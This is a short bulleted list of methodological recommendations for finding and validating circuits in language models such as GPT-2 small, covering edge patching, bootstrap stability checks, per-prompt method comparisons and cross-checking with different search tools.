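- **Patch the edges near the cut-off.** In GPT-2 small, patching 200 edges on 100 prompts takes 20,000 forward passes, compared with 3.2 million for every edge. Edges that connect the embedding to the rest of the circuit deserve a check even if they score low, and random-subset patching can put a bound on the effects of the others.
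- **Repeat the whole search.** Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For circuits of equal size, this means sharing 89% of their edges. Circuit size and faithfulness belong next to this figure, since a circuit with one edge can easily be stable.
- **Test on the same new prompts.** Comparing two methods prompt by prompt, and repeating the comparison for each search sample, gives the spread of the difference between them. Results for each template will show whether an average hides several circuits.
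- **Match the test to the circuit.** A circuit made of edges needs an edge-level test. The report should state the replacement values, the token positions and the order of averaging.
- **Try a different kind of search.** Seth and colleagues included gradient, pruning and trained-mask methods in CircuitKIT so that users can compare their circuits on one task. An edge that only the gradient methods leave out is a good candidate for exact patching.
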